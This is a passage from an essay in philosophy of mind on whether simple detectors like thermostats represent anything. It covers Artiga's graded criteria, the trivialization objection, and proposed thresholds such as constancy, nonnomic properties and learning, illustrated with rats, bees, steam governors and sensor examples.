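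One model of this comparison uses the average direction of the landmarks. Suppose there is a tree ten metres north of the food and a rock ten metres east of it. Write each direction as an arrow of length 1, with its eastward part first and its northward part second. From the food, the tree is at (0, 1) and the rock at (1, 0), so the bee stores their average, (0.5, 0.5). Later the bee is ten metres east and ten metres north of the food. The tree is now due west, at (−1, 0), and the rock due south, at (0, −1), so the average is (−0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the stored average from the current one gives

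(−0.5, −0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−1, −1),

which points south-west, straight at the food. Researchers disagree about which calculation bees really perform, but Artiga argues that all the main models involve several operations.

DEF5 adds offline use, illustrated by the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell there fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Before a rat runs a path, the cells for that path sometimes fire in the order the rat will pass through their locations. Shea suggests that a rat could choose the shortest route by choosing the shortest sequence. Artiga adopts this as a supposition. It is the least secure part of the case because it concerns the use of relations among the cells.

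There is stronger evidence that rats use the cells individually. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating the place cells for a rewarded location made animals behave as if they were there when they were somewhere else. In another experiment, researchers gave sleeping rats rewarding brain stimulation whenever a certain place cell fired. When the rats woke up, they headed for that cell's location. The cell's activity during sleep did not depend on where the rat was at the time, but it affected where the rat later went. Older behavioural evidence is less reliable. In the 1930s Edward Tolman found that rats who had learnt a roundabout route took a more direct one as soon as the familiar route was blocked, but Rutar and colleagues note that some attempts to repeat this result failed.

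### Whether the features belong together

DEF5 picks out the cases that philosophers usually have in mind when they contrast maps with detectors. Artiga has two doubts about whether this helps them. The first is that the added features may explain the contrast by themselves. Detectors and rats both use a structural correspondence, at least in a loose sense, but only rats are clear cases of representation. Rats also have something like offline use, which we already had reason to associate with representing, since a representation can be about something absent. So the best explanation may be that offline use makes the rat's map a clear case, and that the correspondence contributes little.

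One reply is that offline use may matter only when the system has a correspondence to use offline. The stuck needle is completely independent of input, but that doesn't help when the needle has no correspondence to the fuel. If this reply is right, neither feature is enough on its own.

Artiga also doubts that the features cluster. A concept is useful in science when it picks out properties that tend to occur together, even if imperfectly. If sensitivity to relations, rich operations and offline use vary independently, a concept that requires all three is arbitrary. Artiga compares it with the concept of innateness, which the philosopher Paul Griffiths criticised for treating three ideas as one: that a trait develops in a fixed way, that it is typical of the species, and that it is what development is meant to produce.

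In these examples, some of the features occur without the others. Synchrony involves sensitivity to a relation without rich operations, template matching involves rich operations without full offline use, and the circadian clock runs offline with very little else. But these few mechanisms were chosen because they differ, so they don't show how often the features occur together in nature. The features could still cluster, just as flight and other typical bird features do even though penguins don't fly. Settling the question would require a survey of many mechanisms that weren't chosen for their differences.

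There are also reasons to expect some clustering. A system probably couldn't subtract one vehicle from another unless some component responded to the difference between them, so systems with rich operations may also be sensitive to relations. Offline use may also require richness when the target is complicated. A clock can run in the dark with so little structure because one day is much like the next, but a rat planning a route through a maze needs a separate state for each of many places.

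Richness itself may not be a single scale. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, reads Artiga's definitions as finer and finer versions of one type of structural representation, and argues that the term also covers other types. A map is a single vehicle whose parts stand in relations to each other. In a simulation, the relevant relations are the steps from one state to the next, as when a shop's computer subtracts the goods sold from the goods in stock. There is no obvious way to compare distances on a map with steps in a program to decide which structure is richer.

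### Five systems compared

The table places five of the examples on both scales. Here, "the cricket's cell" means the simple on-off cell in Artiga's thought experiment. As before, one system ranks above another only if it is higher on at least one scale and lower on neither.

| System | Richness of the structure used | Independence from current input |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Two states | Almost none |
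| Cricket's bat-detecting cell | Two states | Almost none |
| Circadian clock | Many times of day, in a fixed cycle | Runs for weeks in darkness, with some drift |
| Bee that matches templates | Detailed scenes and several operations on them | Stores one scene, but needs a current view to compare it with |
| Rat with place cells | Many places, the distances between them and probably several operations | Active in sleep, at rest and before a run |

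The clock, the bee and the rat all rank above the thermostat and the cricket's cell. The rat also ranks above the bee if, as Shea suggests, the rat uses the relations among its place cells. The thermostat and the cricket's cell tie, though one could put the thermostat slightly ahead because it in effect compares the coil's bend with the dial's setting, whereas the cell in the example only switches on and off.

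The bee and the clock can't be ranked, because the bee uses much more structure but can't steer by its snapshot without looking around, while the clock keeps running in total darkness. The rat also uses more structure than the clock, but whether it ranks higher depends on what decoupling means. If decoupling means independence at a given moment, the rat ranks higher, because when its place cells fire during sleep they are as independent of its location as the clock is of daylight. If it means how long a state can keep matching its target without correction, the clock may do better, in which case the two can't be ranked.

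Adding up each system's scores on the two scales would give a single ranking, but the ranking would depend on how the scales are weighted. Suppose the clock scores 1 for richness and 3 for independence, and the bee scores 3 and 1. The bee ranks higher if richness has more weight, and the clock ranks higher if independence does. The scores also depend on the units. The finest spring has 50,000 times as many states as the switch but can carry less than 17 times as many bits, so changing from states to bits could reverse the ranking even if the weights stayed the same.

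Pohl and colleagues, who use different dimensions, deny that any region of their space corresponds to stronger evidence of representation than the others. Rutar and colleagues mention the idea that a state is more like a representation the more finely it varies and the more decoupled it is, but say that working it out would take a full research programme. Such a programme would have to justify how much weight it gives each scale, and the two scales alone don't favour any particular weighting. A biologist studying how mice keep regular hours in a dark cage has good reason to care more about independence, while one studying how bees find a feeder has good reason to care more about richness. They could rank the clock and the bee in opposite orders while agreeing about how both work.

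## Whether calling a thermostat a representer explains anything

A thermostat can come last in a ranking of representations and still not belong in the ranking. According to the trivialization objection, it doesn't belong there, because someone who understands the strip, the switch and the furnace learns nothing more from hearing that the strip represents the temperature. As an argument, the objection goes like this:

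1. A state represents something only if saying so helps to explain what the system does.
2. The causes, effects and function of a thermostat's strip explain everything the thermostat does.
3. If they explain everything, then saying that the strip represents the temperature explains nothing more.
4. So the strip does not represent the temperature.
5. So any criterion that counts the strip as a representation is wrong.

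Artiga calls reasoning of this kind the Exclusion Argument and finds it in the work of at least eight philosophers.

### Bacteria, steam engines and gun parts

Some bacteria that need water with little oxygen contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and so lead the bacteria to deeper water. In a misleading magnetic field, the bacteria swim the wrong way. One could say that the magnetosome then misrepresents where the safe water is. Michael Rescorla, whom Artiga quotes, calls this way of talking "an explanatory flourish", because biochemistry already explains how the bacterium moves. A usually reliable correlation has simply failed. Ethologists say that honeybees' dances represent the location of food, and Rescorla thinks we can replace this claim too with claims about correlations and biological functions. Tyler Burge, on whom Rescorla draws, accepts that we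 can assign accuracy conditions to very simple sensory states, but says that this "yields no empirical illumination". Burge objects only to treating simple sensing as representation, and by his own criterion perception does represent.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case about a machine, James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the vertical satisfies

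cos θ = g / (lΩ²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. If the arms are 40 centimetres long, θ is about 47 degrees at 57 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 67. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed.

Van Gelder brought the governor into the debate in 1995, as Egan notes, and presented it as a machine that works without representations. He compared it with an imaginary computing governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. The real governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine's speed affect each other at the same time, and van Gelder thought this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. He also pointed out that the arms' angle matches the speed only when both are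 steady, because the arms take time to rise and fall.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the speed. The valve can't respond directly to how fast a flywheel is turning, so the arms put the speed into a form that the linkage can use. The arms' delay in responding is not a serious problem for this reply, since a thermometer also takes time to register a fever. Unlike a crank, which only has to convert a push into a turn, the arms do their job only if their height suits the engine's actual speed. This difference answers the possible objection that the arms merely convert speed into height.

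Intuitions about such devices vary a good deal. Egan discusses a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove with the same curves. Ramsey, who denies that the governor represents anything, thinks the car uses a representation of the tunnel. According to Egan, François Tonneau objects that by this standard a key represents a lock.

Ramsey's own objection to detectors differs slightly from the Exclusion Argument. In *Demands on a representational theory*, he compares representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy needed a solid sphere to hold the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus held that the Earth turned instead, so he no longer needed the sphere, but he kept it. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have similarly kept the word "representation" for states that merely respond to one thing and cause another. If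 every such state represents, even a purely mechanical theory of the mind is a representational theory, and the claim that minds work by representing things could hardly turn out false.

Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, concludes that receptor representations are not a useful posit for cognitive science. He objects that theorists give receptors the job of a relay, which goes off in one condition and sets something else off. If that were enough for representing, the firing pin of a gun would represent the pull on the trigger, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. He is not objecting that we can describe receptors in purely causal terms.

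In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi replies that scientists don't say such things about guns. Akagi says they ascribe representations only to things they see as organisms, with goals, behaviour that promotes those goals, and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A frog easily qualifies. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, and a gun hardly qualifies. The thermostat presumably falls between Herbert and the gun. Akagi is describing how scientists use the word "representation", but leaves open whether they are right to use it that way.

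### A room at 23 degrees

Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees, but its strip reads three degrees low. At 23 degrees the strip has the shape an accurate one would have at 20, so it leaves the contact only when the room reaches 23, and the furnace keeps the room at about that temperature. This account mentions only the shape of the metal and the position of the contact, and it fully explains why the furnace stops when it does.

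We could say instead that the strip gives a false reading, and that the rest of the thermostat responds to the reading just as it should. Let the sensor's error be its reading minus the true temperature, which is −3 in this case. Then

room temperature = setting − error = 20 − (−3) = 23.

This rule also covers thermostats with electronic sensors or gas-filled bellows, provided that the error is constant and the furnace is powerful enough. Someone who has never seen inside the casing can use the rule to work out that turning the dial down to 17 will bring the room to 20. Explaining the thermostat by how its metal bends works only for designs with metal strips, so we would need a new explanation for every other design.

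When we call the reading false, we also say that something has failed, and where. Nothing in the physics of the strip makes 23 degrees worse than 20. A room at 23 degrees is a failure only because the thermostat is supposed to keep the room at the setting. The switch and the furnace are doing what they should in a room as cold as the reading indicates, so the fault is in the reading.

The thermostat's false reading doesn't explain why the strip has the wrong shape. Someone may have knocked it. Nor does the false reading help us predict anything about this thermostat that we couldn't work out from the metal, the contact and the dial. We can make the reading true without touching the strip, by shifting the numbers on the dial by three degrees. So whether the reading is false depends on how the strip, the dial and the room temperature match up.

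A critic could accept all this and still avoid the word "false". A leaking heart valve fails at its job without misrepresenting anything, and an engineer can say that the strip has an offset of three degrees. But the offset is the difference between the room's actual temperature and the temperature at which the strip's shape would be right. The valve has no comparable offset, because leaking would not be right in any condition of the body. Someone who says that the strip misrepresents the temperature means much the same by "error" as the engineer means by "offset", so for a device this simple, the two sides may disagree about little more than which word to use.

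### Why the furnace runs and why a robot arrives

Even if the metal explains every switch of the furnace, it may not explain why the thermostat was designed to work that way. Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of an event, which explains why it happens now, from its structuring cause, which explains why one kind of event leads to another in that system. Suppose the faulty thermostat is running the furnace in a room already at 22 degrees. The triggering cause is the strip's shape, which an accurate strip would have at 19 degrees. The structuring cause is that accurate strips have this shape when the room is colder than 20, which is why the manufacturer designed the thermostat to start the furnace when the strip takes that shape.

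According to Dretske, content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. It explains why the thermostat's metal strip controls the furnace, while the bending of the strip explains why the furnace started at six o'clock, so the two explanations don't compete. If Dretske is right, premise 3 holds only for a theorist who wanted to explain only the switching.

The thermostat is an imperfect example because its structuring cause works through the manufacturer's beliefs. In animals, learning or natural selection can take the manufacturer's place, though Dretske thought only learning made content explanatory. He imagined a freak change that made the cell with which a moth detects bats respond to potential mates instead. The moth would still flee, so the cell's current information makes no difference to the moth's behaviour. Artiga replies that the same would be true of a moth that had learned to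 flee, until it had time to learn something else.

Ramsey's objection to Dretske applies to both learned and innate states. According to *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey accuses Dretske of assuming that if a part is in a system because it carries information, then its job is to carry information. A gardener who plants a tree for afternoon shade, for example, relies on the link between shadow and sun, but the shadow's job is to keep people cool. The strip in a thermostat has no such separate job, because its bending is useful only in that it switches the furnace on and off to suit the temperature.

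Shea uses content to explain success in the world. Artiga describes Shea's example of a robot that drives along a line to a power source and stops there. One component, r, corresponds to the distance the robot has travelled. Another subtracts r from a fixed number, t, to give the distance left, δ, and a third sets the speed of the wheels according to δ. If the power source is ten metres from the start and r has reached 4, then

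δ = t − r = 10 − 4 = 6,

and the robot has six metres to go.

The robot's wiring explains every turn of its wheels, wherever the power source is. To explain why the robot *reaches* the power source, we also have to mention that r matches the distance travelled and that t matches the distance to the source. A mismatch can likewise explain failure. If r were always three metres too low, the robot would be 13 metres from the start when r reached 10 and it stopped. It would overshoot for the same reason that the faulty thermostat overheats the room.

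Shea also requires robustness, meaning that the system produces its outcome across a range of inputs and conditions. The thermostat meets this standard fairly well, since it brings the room to the set temperature from 12 degrees or 17, on calm nights and windy ones. Many detectors do worse because they give one response to one cue. Artiga answers that robustness makes a system succeed more often but isn't what makes its content explanatory. Artiga adds that Shea's conditions are sufficient for representing, not necessary, so detectors that fail them might represent in some other way. Ward gives robustness a larger role in states that direct behaviour, and holds that such representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary.

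### Bending the strip back

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use James Woodward's theory of causation to make the link between correspondence and success more precise. On this theory, X causes Y if there are background conditions in which intervening on X alone would change Y. Let X be the degree of similarity between a rat's inner map and a maze, and let Y be the rat's success at finding food there. If similarity causes success, the rat should do worse the more experimenters distort the map.

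Past a certain point, making a map more similar to what it represents stops helping. An extremely detailed map is unwieldy, and it might also make worse predictions by fitting accidents of past experience that won't happen again, which statisticians call overfitting.

One might object that the experimenters change only the rat's brain, so we should attribute the rat's success to the brain's structure and not to similarity. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the brain's structure affects how the rat acts, but whether those actions succeed also depends on the maze. To illustrate, suppose three thermostats are set to 20, and we bend the strip in each so that it reads three degrees higher than before.

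| Strip at first | Room before | Room after | Distance from the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 degrees low | 23 | 20 | Falls from 3 to 0 |
| Reads 1.5 degrees low | 21.5 | 18.5 | Stays at 1.5 |
| Accurate | 20 | 17 | Rises from 0 to 3 |

The same change to the metal always makes the room three degrees cooler, but it repairs one thermostat, ruins another and leaves the third as inaccurate as before. To predict which will happen, we need to know how well the strip's shape matched the temperature before the change. Here too, more precision helps only up to a limit, because a furnace that responded to every hundredth of a degree would switch on and off all day.

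Gładziejewski and Miłkowski wouldn't say that these thermostats use structural representations, since they think the order of a strip's shapes is irrelevant to how it works. Only the accuracy of the readings varies in the table, and even a two-state detector can be more or less accurate. The table shows that a relation between the strip and the room makes a causal difference, so a complete causal account has to include that relation. But the figures don't show that we should call it representation, and van Gelder could accept all of them.

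### Artiga's three replies

Artiga's reply to the Exclusion Argument concerns premise 3. Suppose that air pressure, wind and cloud completely explain why it rained in Paris last Monday. God's intentions would be something over and above the weather, so they have nothing left to explain. But we could still say that a cold front brought the rain, because a cold front just is a certain arrangement of air. Artiga thinks representation is like the cold front. According to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function, the cricket's bat-detecting cell represents bats *because* it has a certain function within a system that produces and uses its signals. Explanations by that function therefore don't compete with explanations by representation. Anyone who claims that they do has assumed that teleosemantics is false, and so can't use the Exclusion Argument to refute it.

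This is a good defence against the argument, but on its own it would protect almost any definition. The imaginary theorist who calls germs "representations" could also say that being a representation just is being a germ, so explaining an illness by germs doesn't compete with explaining it by representations. A defender of teleosemantics has to give some reason to think states with the right functions do what we expect representations to do.

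Artiga offers such reasons in the later paper on detectors. One is that false content can explain failure. Clothes moths fly into traps baited with pheromones, although the traps contain no females. Pointing out that pheromones correlate with females doesn't help much, because they also correlate with night-time and forests, and there may even be more traps than females giving off the scent. Artiga argues that females are singled out because the moth's mechanism has the function of leading it to them. Artiga goes too far in denying that the moth's flight has a purely causal explanation, since the chemistry of scent and nerve cells surely provides one. But chemistry doesn't explain why the flight is a mistake. It would also be wrong to call the flight a malfunction, because nothing in the moth is broken, unlike the strip that reads three degrees low.

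Ascribing content can also lead researchers to new questions. Once biologists thought that a certain nerve cell in crickets signalled the presence of bats, they could ask which feature of its firing carried the signal. They found that bursts of firing, but not isolated spikes, reliably signalled where the ultrasound came from and predicted how the cricket would respond. Ascribing content also lets us group mechanisms that differ chemically. Ant species recognise dead nestmates by different chemicals, and then scatter the bodies, bury them, eat them or store them in special chambers. We can describe all these species as detecting corpses, just as we can describe thermostats of every design as reading the temperature. A sceptic might instead group the ants by what they do with corpses, and Artiga accepts that this unites them as well.

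A critic making what Artiga calls the Contrast Argument looks for a feature relevant to being a representation that clear cases of representation have and detectors lack. Kim Sterelny's version compares piping plovers with ants. Plovers lure predators away from their nests with a distracting display, which they adjust to the predator's line of approach, its distance from the nest and the level of threat. Because many different sights can trigger the display, approaching danger explains it better than any particular sight does. Argentine ants, by contrast, respond to particular chemicals. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Sterelny concludes that plovers represent danger but ants do not represent death.

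Artiga replies that ants could have evolved to recognise corpses in some other way and would still have removed them. Death therefore also explains the behaviour, if we consider a wide enough range of possible histories. Sterelny might object that only possibilities with the same evolutionary history are relevant. Artiga argues that we would then also have to deny that human infants have innate representations triggered by fixed cues, such as the suggested representation of spiders. Experiments found that five-month-olds respond differently to pictures of things shaped like spiders. The comparison with infants will persuade only those who already think that infants represent spiders. A critic who considers the ants' response a mere reflex could say the same of the infants' response.

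The Reductio Argument is that liberal theories also count absurd things, such as saliva, as representations. Artiga accepts some of these cases, but also suggests that the link between a representation and its effect must be somewhat arbitrary. Male sticklebacks attack rivals that have red bellies, and many other brain states could have linked the sight of red to the attack. Saliva's link to digestion is much less arbitrary. If a theory still admits a few odd cases after such repairs, Artiga would treat them as a drawback to be weighed against the theory's successes.

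### Content as a gloss

Egan rejects Ramsey and Dretske's shared assumption that a state's content must help to explain what the state does. On Egan's view, the scientific theory of an ability like vision describes inner states, the conditions in the world those states vary with, the processes that operate on them and the mathematical function those processes compute. This description is enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Content belongs to a gloss, which scientists add to connect the theory with the ability they set out to explain, such as seeing where things are. A gloss can also stand in for a mechanism that scientists have not yet found. David Marr, for example, labelled a structure in his theory of vision EDGE, after what it was supposed to represent.

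Bechtel objects that neuroscientists who study how rats navigate are trying to discover what certain cells represent, so content is more than a gloss. Egan answers that the neuroscientists are trying to discover what makes the cells fire and how the firing affects behaviour. In Egan's view, once they know that, "the theoretical heavy lifting is done", and saying that a cell represents a location is just a convenient summary.

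If Egan is right that a complete theory of the rat's navigation wouldn't mention content either, the trivialization objection excludes too much, since it rules out the rat's map along with the thermostat's strip. Egan avoids this result by justifying content through its usefulness to scientists. The inner states are real and have effects, and they count as representations when a theory of some cognitive ability identifies them and its gloss assigns them contents. Egan adds that this view has no implications for governors or Venus flytraps, because it concerns only explanations of cognition.

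A view like Egan's fits the thermostat well. Suppose an accurate thermostat hangs in a draughty hallway that is always three degrees colder than the living room. When the dial is set to 20, the living room stays at 23, and the family sitting there may complain that the thermostat reads three degrees low. A technician who tests its bimetallic strip on a bench will find nothing wrong. The family and the technician disagree only if the strip's bend has a single correct content. On a view like Egan's, the family can take the bend to represent the living room's temperature and the technician can take it to represent the strip's own, because they are explaining different things.

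If scientists' purposes help to determine what a rat's brain cells represent, then facts about the rat alone don't determine whether its map is accurate. That seems odd, since a rat with a distorted map would get lost whether or not anyone was trying to explain its behavior. Egan can reply that the rat gets lost because its brain doesn't match the maze, and that this mismatch doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But other philosophers would say that this kind of mismatch is what they mean by misrepresentation.

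### A gain that comes in degrees

An intermediate position is that representational descriptions explain a little about thermostats but much more about rats. We can predict a room's temperature at each thermostat setting from a single number, the sensor's error. This is useful, but an account in terms of bending metal is nearly as short. Suppose that a rat's map covers 20 places and that the rat uses it to travel from any of them to any other. The positions of those 20 places on the map would help to explain all 20 × 19 = 380 possible trips, and if one place were out of position, we could expect trouble on the 38 trips that start or end there. Without the map, we would have to trace the activity of a huge number of nerve cells on every trip.

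Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe a continuum that fits this view, in which structural representations vary in richness, decoupling and how flexibly their consumers can use them. A switch that can only start a furnace leaves one kind of behaviour to explain, but an animal can use the same map to find food, avoid danger or return home. We learn more by identifying a correspondence when more behaviours depend on it.

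Whether this answers the trivialization objection depends on how much explanatory help premise 1 requires. If any help is enough, the thermostat meets the requirement, because the rule about sensor error covers every design of sensor. If a state has to be a *great* help, the thermostat fails, but the premise is then implausible. A map of a straight corridor with a door at each end is still a map, even though nobody needs it to find their way. Artiga makes a similar point in reply to the Exclusion Argument, that representations have to be explanatory in general but not in every case.

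The intermediate position concedes to Ramsey that if a thermostat represents, then saying only that a brain state represents something is not very informative. Ramsey wanted the claim that minds work by representing things to be a substantial one that could turn out false. Someone who counts thermostats as representers can still make substantial claims, but those claims must be about how much a system represents, in what detail and for what uses.

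Even if calling something a representer explains more in some cases than in others, that doesn't show that representation itself comes in degrees. How much the description explains depends partly on what people already know. To someone who can't open the thermostat's casing, "it reads three degrees low" may be the best available explanation of a hot room, while to the manufacturer it is shorthand for a fault in the metal strip. The strip is the same in both cases, so it doesn't represent the temperature more for one of them than for the other. A critic also can't show that the thermostat fails to represent just by pointing out how little the description helps an expert. The critic has to identify something the thermostat lacks and explain why representation requires it.

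## Proposed thresholds that would exclude thermostats

Philosophers who want a threshold for representation that excludes thermostats have proposed requiring perceptual constancy, the ability to respond to the right kinds of property, having been shaped by learning, or something in the system that uses its states actively enough. An engineer could build a sensor that corrects its temperature reading for humidity, or a thermostat that learns when a household gets up. If a proposal counts either device as representing, its defenders have to accept that or find some further difference between the device and an animal.

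### Seeing a square table from a chair

As you walk around a square table, its image on your retina keeps changing shape, but you still see one square table. This is perceptual constancy, the ability to track one property while the stimulation varies. People also have constancies for size, distance, colour and loudness. Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that constancy is hard to achieve because each retinal image could have had many causes. A square table seen from a chair and a table with unequal sides seen from above can produce the same image. On Tyler Burge's account, the visual system handles this with "formation principles", regular ways of processing stimulation that favour likely causes over unlikely ones. Few tables change shape as people walk past them, so the system in effect ignores that possibility, automatically and without the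 perceiver having to reason about tables.

Burge argued in 2010 that a sensory state is a perceptual representation if and only if it is an exercise of a constancy mechanism. He accepts that such states also have the biological function of indicating something, but he thinks this function isn't enough for representation, because a state can be useful without being accurate. A quick detector that raises many false alarms may keep an animal alive better than a slow, accurate one. He thinks constancy makes accuracy relevant because it separates how things are from how they affect the perceiver. An ordinary thermostat has no such constancy, since its coil bends with its own temperature.

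Peter Schulte, unlike Burge, thinks that we can reduce representation to functions and correlations. In 2015 he added constancy to a function-based theory to solve what he calls the breadth-of-application problem, the complaint that such theories count too many states as representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out that Kim Sterelny and William Ramsey made similar complaints before Burge. They also call Schulte's 2015 analysis of constancy "rather sketchy" and refer readers to a fuller one from 2021. On Schulte's proposal, the process that produces a representation must have the function of producing it in some distant condition, and do so in response to a range of stimuli that each indicate that condition. This excludes vasopressin if only one kind of stimulus releases it.

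Schulte follows Sterelny in arguing that constancy makes a new kind of explanation possible. Artiga illustrates the idea with Barcelona's victory in the 2015 Champions League. We can explain the win by listing every pass and Luis Suárez's goal, or by saying that Barcelona controlled the midfield. We also learn from the second explanation that Barcelona would probably have won even if Suárez had missed. Sterelny's explanation that the plover displays because danger is approaching has the same advantage.

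The humidity-correcting sensor has a simple form of constancy. Suppose the uncorrected reading r rises by one degree for every degree of temperature T, but also by one degree for every 20 percentage points of humidity h:

r = T + h/20.

If humidity raises a sensor's temperature reading by h/20 degrees, where h is the percentage humidity, a room at 20 degrees gives a reading of 22 at 40 per cent humidity and 23 at 60 per cent. If we add a humidity gauge and a circuit that subtracts h/20, the output is 20 in both cases.

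A defender of Burge could object that nothing is ambiguous here, because the two measurements together determine the temperature. So suppose we remove the humidity gauge and set the circuit to ignore sudden rises, since a hot shower can add two degrees to the reading within minutes, while rooms seldom warm up that fast. The circuit now favours a likely cause over an unlikely one, as formation principles do. It is even subject to an illusion, because it will treat real warmth as steam if someone lights a stove nearby. Digital cameras work similarly when they correct for yellowish lamplight so that white paper looks white in the photograph.

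Burge can exclude these devices because they have no biological functions. But he would then be excluding them because of their history rather than because they lack constancy, and an animal could evolve the same circuit. Adams and Maher argue, more radically, that if mere sensory responses don't represent, exercises of constancy mechanisms don't either, because the differences between the two are too small. The circuit gives their argument some support, since all we added to the sensor was a rule about sudden rises.

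Honeybees are a hard case for the view that representation requires constancy. When a bee smells a familiar flower in the hive, it may fly to the place where those flowers grow. The bee's internal state may have only one kind of trigger, a certain mixture of chemicals at its antennae. But the bee combines the scent with a memory of a location, and rewards can change what it does next time. It would be strange to deny that this state represents anything just because the scent is easy to detect.

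Constancy also comes in degrees. Artiga mentions auditory neurons in guinea pigs that adjust their sensitivity during a long sound, which is at most a weak form of it. To measure the sensor's constancy, let u be the error that humidity adds to the reading, and let c be the share of this error that the circuit removes. The output is then

T + (1 − c)u.

When c is 0 there is no correction, and when c is 1 the correction is perfect. Ignoring signs, the output differs from the room's temperature by (1 − c)u and from the raw sensor reading by cu. So when c is above one half, the output is closer to the room's temperature than to the raw reading, and someone predicting the device's behavior does better to assume that the output matches the room's temperature. This crossover is a definite point on a smooth scale, but its position depends on the method of prediction. Someone who knew how much temperature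 and humidity usually vary could make better use of the raw reading, which would move the crossover higher.

It is less clear that representation begins at the crossover. Artiga suggests that a contrast of this kind may show a difference in what the sensors represent, not in whether they represent. The uncorrected sensor might represent a mixture of warmth and damp at its surface, and the corrected one the temperature of the room. In that case, constancy helps to explain what a state represents, but not why it represents anything at all.

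### Crumpled shirts and the sun

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations, distinguished organisms that have such representations from things that don't by the kinds of property they can respond to. According to Silvers's *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), Fodor suggested that without a principled distinction we would have no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips.

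Fodor's "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986) relies on a distinction between nomic and nonnomic properties. Nomic properties, such as the intensity of light, figure in laws of nature. Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic, because no law covers crumpled shirts as such. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away from bright light, responds only to nomic properties, and so does a thermostat. But a man can see that his shirt is crumpled and iron it. In Fodor's view, the shirt's nomic properties produce states in the man from which he unconsciously infers that the thing is a crumpled shirt. The premises and conclusion of an inference have to represent something, so the man must have representations.

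Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, attributes this criterion to Fodor: an organism has representations if and only if it can respond to nonnomic properties. An obvious objection is that someone could build a fairly reliable detector of crumpled shirts. Campbell thinks Fodor has a good answer, that the detector would really respond to typical features of shirts. But the same seems true of a man who irons a crumpled shirt. If the shirt's nomic features cause his inner states, and these states cause him to iron it, we can explain the ironing without mentioning that it is a shirt. Similarly, someone who mistakes a film stunt for an accident will call for help just as they would at a real accident.

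Fodor offered three signs that an organism is responding to a nonnomic property. It may say so, as when a man says "That's a crumpled shirt". Its behaviour may correlate with shirts better than with any particular set of features. And other organisms may respond differently to the same features because they have different information. Campbell accepts that these signs separate people from paramecia, but objects that we can't tell whether the signs are reliable unless we already know which organisms have representations. We could say that a paramecium flees from the sun and mistakes a lamp for it. Being the sun is presumably a nonnomic property, so to reject this description we would need to know that the paramecium doesn't represent the sun, which is what the criterion was meant to settle.

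The humidity-correcting sensor fails Fodor's test, since temperature is a nomic property however a device measures it. The thermostat that learns a schedule does better. Suppose it uses a clock, a light sensor and a motion sensor to turn on the furnace when the household seems to be getting up. Getting up is a nonnomic property, since no law of nature covers it. The thermostat can't report what it is responding to, but it shows the other two of Fodor's three signs, since many combinations of time, light and movement can set it off, and the same model in a night nurse's home would learn to respond differently to the same signals. The second sign is also a matter of degree, since behaviour can correlate slightly or much better with a nonnomic property than with any set of features. Silvers concludes that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

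### A thermostat that learns when people get up

Fred Dretske thought the important difference was whether a state controls behaviour because of learning. He argued that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why any individual has it, whereas learning changes the individual. Similarly, a club's rule of admitting only swimmers explains why all its members can swim, but not why Anna, one of the members, can.

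Artiga replies that selection also changes which new traits are likely to arise, and so helps explain how something like the eye came about. He concedes that philosophers still disagree about whether selection can explain why a particular animal has a trait. He adds that Dretske's theory only has to explain why the link between a state and a movement persists, and that selection can explain this.

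Suppose that the motion sensor in the learning thermostat at first has no effect on the furnace. Let w be the strength of the link between them, starting at 0. Every morning that someone walks through the hall and then turns up the heat, the thermostat increases w by a fifth of its distance from 1:

new w = w + 0.2(1 − w).

Over four such mornings, w rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and then 0.59. If the furnace starts whenever there is movement and w is above 0.5, the motion signal has now gained control of the furnace because it indicated that someone would soon want heat. This is very close to what Dretske meant by recruitment through learning.

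The same thermostat also has a temperature sensor, which the manufacturer connected to the furnace. On Dretske's view, the content of the motion signal would help to explain what the furnace does, but the content of the temperature reading would not, although both signals come from the same device. Dretske could reply that the thermostat doesn't really learn, because a warm house benefits the residents and not the device. But this reply adds a requirement that the learner have needs of its own, and that requirement, rather than learning, would then exclude the thermostat.

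Plants raise a similar problem, although no manufacturer designed them. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had trained plants to grow towards a source of wind by pairing the wind with light. If the finding is sound, either plants have states whose content explains their behaviour, or learning of this kind isn't enough for representation.

The link's strength, w, grows gradually, but the link gains control on a particular morning because the cutoff is set at 0.5. If the thermostat instead turned the furnace on a little earlier each day as w increased, there would be no single morning when the link gained control. In any case, Artiga points out that Dretske also counted unlearned detectors as representations, so the learning condition is a threshold for content that explains behaviour, not for representation.

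### Sparks, ants and furnaces

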